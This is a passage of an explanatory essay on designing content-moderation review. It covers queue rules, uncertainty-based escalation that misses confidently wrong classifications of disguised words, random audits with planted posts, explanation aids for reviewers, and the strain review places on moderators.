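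Lykouris and Weng measure a moderation rule's regret, its average extra loss compared with an idealised system with the same review capacity. If posts stay in view four times as long, the worst-case regret of relying only on software, or of sending everything to people, grows at least fourfold. The guaranteed limit on BACID's regret only doubles, and Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic rule can improve on that rate of growth. In a simulation in which review capacity repeatedly dropped from 9 to 2, BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse.

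These results assume that the average harm of each type of post is known in advance. In practice the software has to learn it, and can do so only from reviewed posts. Lykouris and Weng simulated this problem with two types of post, one harmful half the time and the other 95% of the time. One version of the software selected posts for review by considering only the losses at stake in each current post. It filled the queue with the first type, because those posts stayed in view ten times as long. Reviewers never saw the second type, so the software never learned to remove it. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by reserving one place in the queue for a post of a type the software had too little data on, and having that post reviewed first.

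This is a good argument for spending some review time on learning, but it is weaker for disguised posts. If the software assigns "turn1p" to the same type as ordinary posts about compost, reviews will show that nearly all posts of that type are harmless, and there will be no reason to reserve a review place for another one. Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers are always right, which is optimistic for disguised posts.

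### When software is confidently wrong

The software's uncertainty about a post is a better guide to its ordinary mistakes than the post's toxicity score. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two using a simulated reviewer who was always right and could read between 0.1% and 20% of comments. Sending this reviewer the comments the software was least certain about consistently gave better overall results than sending the ones with the highest toxicity scores.

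Kivlichan and colleagues calculated uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance that a comment is toxic. Uncertainty peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50% and falls to about 0.02 when *p* is either 2% or 98%. "Turn1p", with a score of 2%, would therefore be at the back of a review queue sorted by uncertainty, along with the most obvious violations. They call such mistakes "inaccurate and certain".

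A platform that tracks only overall accuracy might not notice if its reviewers miss disguised posts. Kivlichan and colleagues show that overall accuracy equals the software's own accuracy plus the share of posts reviewed multiplied by the share of those that the software got wrong. If the software classifies 96% of posts correctly, and reviewers read 1% of posts and correct 40% of those, overall accuracy rises to 96.4%. The increase is the same whether or not any of the corrected posts were disguised.

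Classifiers performed worse on unfamiliar language, and their uncertainty became a less reliable sign of error. Kivlichan and colleagues trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on news comments, which contained more new words and disguised spellings. The chance that a classifier would score a random toxic comment above a random harmless one fell from about 97% to 78%.

Newer systems learn how much to trust a model's confidence. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses experts' answers to estimate how often a language model is right at each level of confidence. It uses low estimates for levels with little feedback, so that it doesn't stop asking for help too early. This corrects for a model's general overconfidence, but the system uses only the confidence level, not the question itself. If 98% of a model's most confident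 moderation decisions were right, the system could learn to accept all of them, including any mistakes about disguised posts in the other 2%. Saketos and colleagues tested it on mathematical and medical questions, not moderation.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision was wrong. The second model used the probabilities the language model gave to each answer, the confidence it reported and whether it had marked the evidence or the policy as unclear. The published costs imply that, for GPT-4o-mini on English text, the second model and the best simple measure of uncertainty each caught about 100 of the 150 mistakes. The second model needed 148 reviews to do this, compared with 331 for the simple measure.

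Bachar and colleagues report that the method cut costs from $132 to $38, and that never asking a person would cost $127. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught mistake twice. Counting it once puts the new method's cost at about $123, so at the prices they assumed, it saves little compared with never asking a person. The method also missed about a third of the mistakes, and its results on videos varied between models. Davidson suggests using the length of a model's reasoning as another signal, because models reason longer about posts that people find difficult. Reasoning length may identify hard decisions, but a model that mistakes "turn1p" for a typo is unlikely to reason about it for long.

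*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can even be more confident on cases where people disagree more, so that escalating only low-confidence cases misses coded language and other content that needs human review. It recommends checking any escalation signal against cases where people disagree.

Comparing two versions of a post is a more promising way to catch disguised content. The system in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) classifies the same content in plain English and in a mixture of languages, and sends it for review if the decisions differ. A platform could do the same with original and corrected spelling. If "turn1p" scores 2 as written and 99 after correction, the difference would send it to a moderator even though both scores were high-confidence. The method works only if the software can undo the disguise, so it wouldn't help with "the purple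 one". *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) instead examines how several AI agents disagree about a post, but leaves a comparison with human reviewers for future work.

### Auditing posts marked safe

A random audit doesn't depend on the software's confidence. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 random posts that software marked safe and find no disguised harm. If a share *p* of all posts marked safe contained it, the chance that the sample would contain none is (1 − *p*)^3000. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.1% and lower for larger shares, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of posts checked.

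A rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 disguised harmful posts in every 10 million. The 0.1% bound assumes that reviewers recognise every disguised post. If they recognise 70%, the chance that a random post contains disguised harm and the reviewer spots it is 0.7*p*, so the upper bound on *p* rises to 0.1% divided by 0.7, or about 0.14%.

| Share of disguised posts that reviewers recognise | Upper bound after 3,000 checks with none found | Equivalent among 10 million posts |
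|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| 70% | 0.14% | 14,000 |
| 41% | 0.24% | 24,000 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 100,000 |

The audit can't show which row applies, because reviewers would report nothing whether there was nothing to find or they had missed everything. The platform therefore needs to plant known disguised posts and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 70 of 100, their recognition rate is probably between about 60% and 78%. A cautious auditor would use 60%, which gives an upper bound of about 0.17%.

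Planted posts can give a misleading rate in several ways:

- **They can be too common.** Adding 100 of them to 3,000 ordinary posts would make about 3% of the pile disguised, and people find targets more easily when they are common. Spreading them over months of normal work would give a more realistic rate.
- **They can be too familiar.** Reviewers who catch every planted "turn1p" may still miss words in photographs, so the platform should measure each family of disguise separately. It can't plant disguises that it doesn't know about.
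- **They can reward suspicion.** Someone who flags every odd spelling will catch all the planted ones. Harmless posts with typing mistakes should be in the pile too, so that the platform can measure false positives.

Planting posts directly in the audit pile tests only the reviewers. A platform could also submit some posts from test accounts whose posts only staff can see. This would test whether the software flags them or a random check picks them up, but not whether users would report them.

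Reviewing 3,000 ordinary posts and 100 planted ones at 18 seconds each takes about 16 hours, which is less than 2% of the time of a team that works 1,000 hours a week. The audit itself may remove hardly any posts, but finding one "turn1p" could lead the platform to correct its software and remove thousands of similar posts. The number of posts removed per hour is therefore a poor measure of an audit's value.

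In a random sample of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues labelled, about 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months after they were posted. A platform couldn't have learned this from its removals, reports or appeals. The figure is weak evidence about disguised posts, though, because labellers can miss those too.

### Helping reviewers see more

Some useful aids take almost no effort to provide. People can search for a hidden word if they know a picture may contain one. Qu and colleagues' annotators found another 540 hateful messages when they looked at blurred and zoomed-out versions of pictures. A review tool could show a thumbnail and a blurred copy next to every suspicious picture, along with what a user wrote when reporting the post.

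Language knowledge is harder to supply. In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German, but at least ten times as many were needed for a similar result in Arabic. At the staffing levels Twitter reported, tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated. An extra hour of review may therefore be worth more from an Arabic speaker than from a German speaker, even before accounting for local coded language.

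Explanations can help people notice an implied meaning. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowd workers to act as moderators for the same 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but weren't. Participants chose one of four responses, from allowing a post to blocking it. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no explanation, the name of the targeted group, or a sentence about the implied stereotype, written either by an expert or by GPT-3.5, now an old model.

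| Explanation | Correct responses to subtly toxic posts |
|---|---|
| None | 44.1% |
| Name of the targeted group | 45.9% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 46.5% |
| Written by an expert | 51.3% |

The expert explanations also raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on posts that only looked toxic. But explanations of any kind increased the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Without explanations, at 44.1% accuracy and 10.6 seconds per post, a reviewer would get about 150 subtly toxic posts right in an hour, compared with about 123 with expert explanations. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing explanations only for difficult posts, but a platform would first have to identify those posts.

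Wrong explanations made people's judgments less accurate. GPT-3.5 correctly explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the four responses into toxic and not toxic, participants who saw GPT-3.5's explanations were right 56.4% of the time, compared with 64.1% for those who saw the experts' explanations. GPT-3.5 described one post, an insulting joke about people from Alabama, as a harmless comparison of two websites. Only 39.8% of the people who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation.

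This over-reliance is especially worrying for disguised posts. A model that doesn't recognize "turn1p" as the banned word "turnip" might describe the post as a friendly remark about compost. The moderator might have spotted the word without help, but the model's description gives them a reason to stop looking.

Professional moderators may be harder to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 text posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the words that identified the target and the abuse. In each set, 10% of the posts were harmless, and another 10% were hateful posts whose explanations, when shown, were wrong.

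The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, while the general policy rules saved no time. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either condition, even on harmless posts or posts with wrong explanations. This doesn't prove that experience protects people from wrong explanations, because the moderators had instructions to judge the post and not the explanation, and the tags pointed to words in the post, which made errors easier to check than in free-text explanations.

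The tags also came mainly from human labels, because the best available model was too unreliable. Calabrese and colleagues tested undisguised hate speech, in which the abusive words can be highlighted. Software that failed to detect a disguised word such as "turn1p" couldn't tag it.

A platform can reduce reviewers' over-reliance on moderation software by asking for their own judgment before showing them the software's result. In an audit, it should mix posts marked safe with ordinary ones and hide the scores, because reviewers who know the software marked every post in a pile safe have another reason to approve them.

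### The cost to reviewers

Review can also harm the people who do it. *Needling Through the Threads* (2025) cites research linking repeated exposure to toxic content with burnout, stress and secondary trauma, which is distress caused by witnessing other people's suffering. A plan that counts only reviewers' hours overlooks the difference in strain between reading harmless posts and reading threats.

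How review time is spent greatly affects how much hatred reviewers see. At 18 seconds per post, a reviewer reads about 200 posts an hour. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as in the Twitter sample, a reviewer checking random posts would see about one hateful post every two hours. A reviewer checking the top 3.2% of posts by score would see about nine an hour. In a queue like the one Calabrese and colleagues created, where 90% of posts were hateful, a reviewer would see about 180 an hour.

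Moving reviewers between the reported queue and random audits would give them some relief while keeping them on useful work. But harmful posts are rare in audits, so reviewers are more likely to miss them, especially if they are already exhausted from the reported queue. A platform could schedule audits at the start of a shift and plant known harmful posts to check whether reviewers miss more of them later in the day. Planted posts also add to reviewers' exposure to harmful content, so they should be no more disturbing than the test requires.
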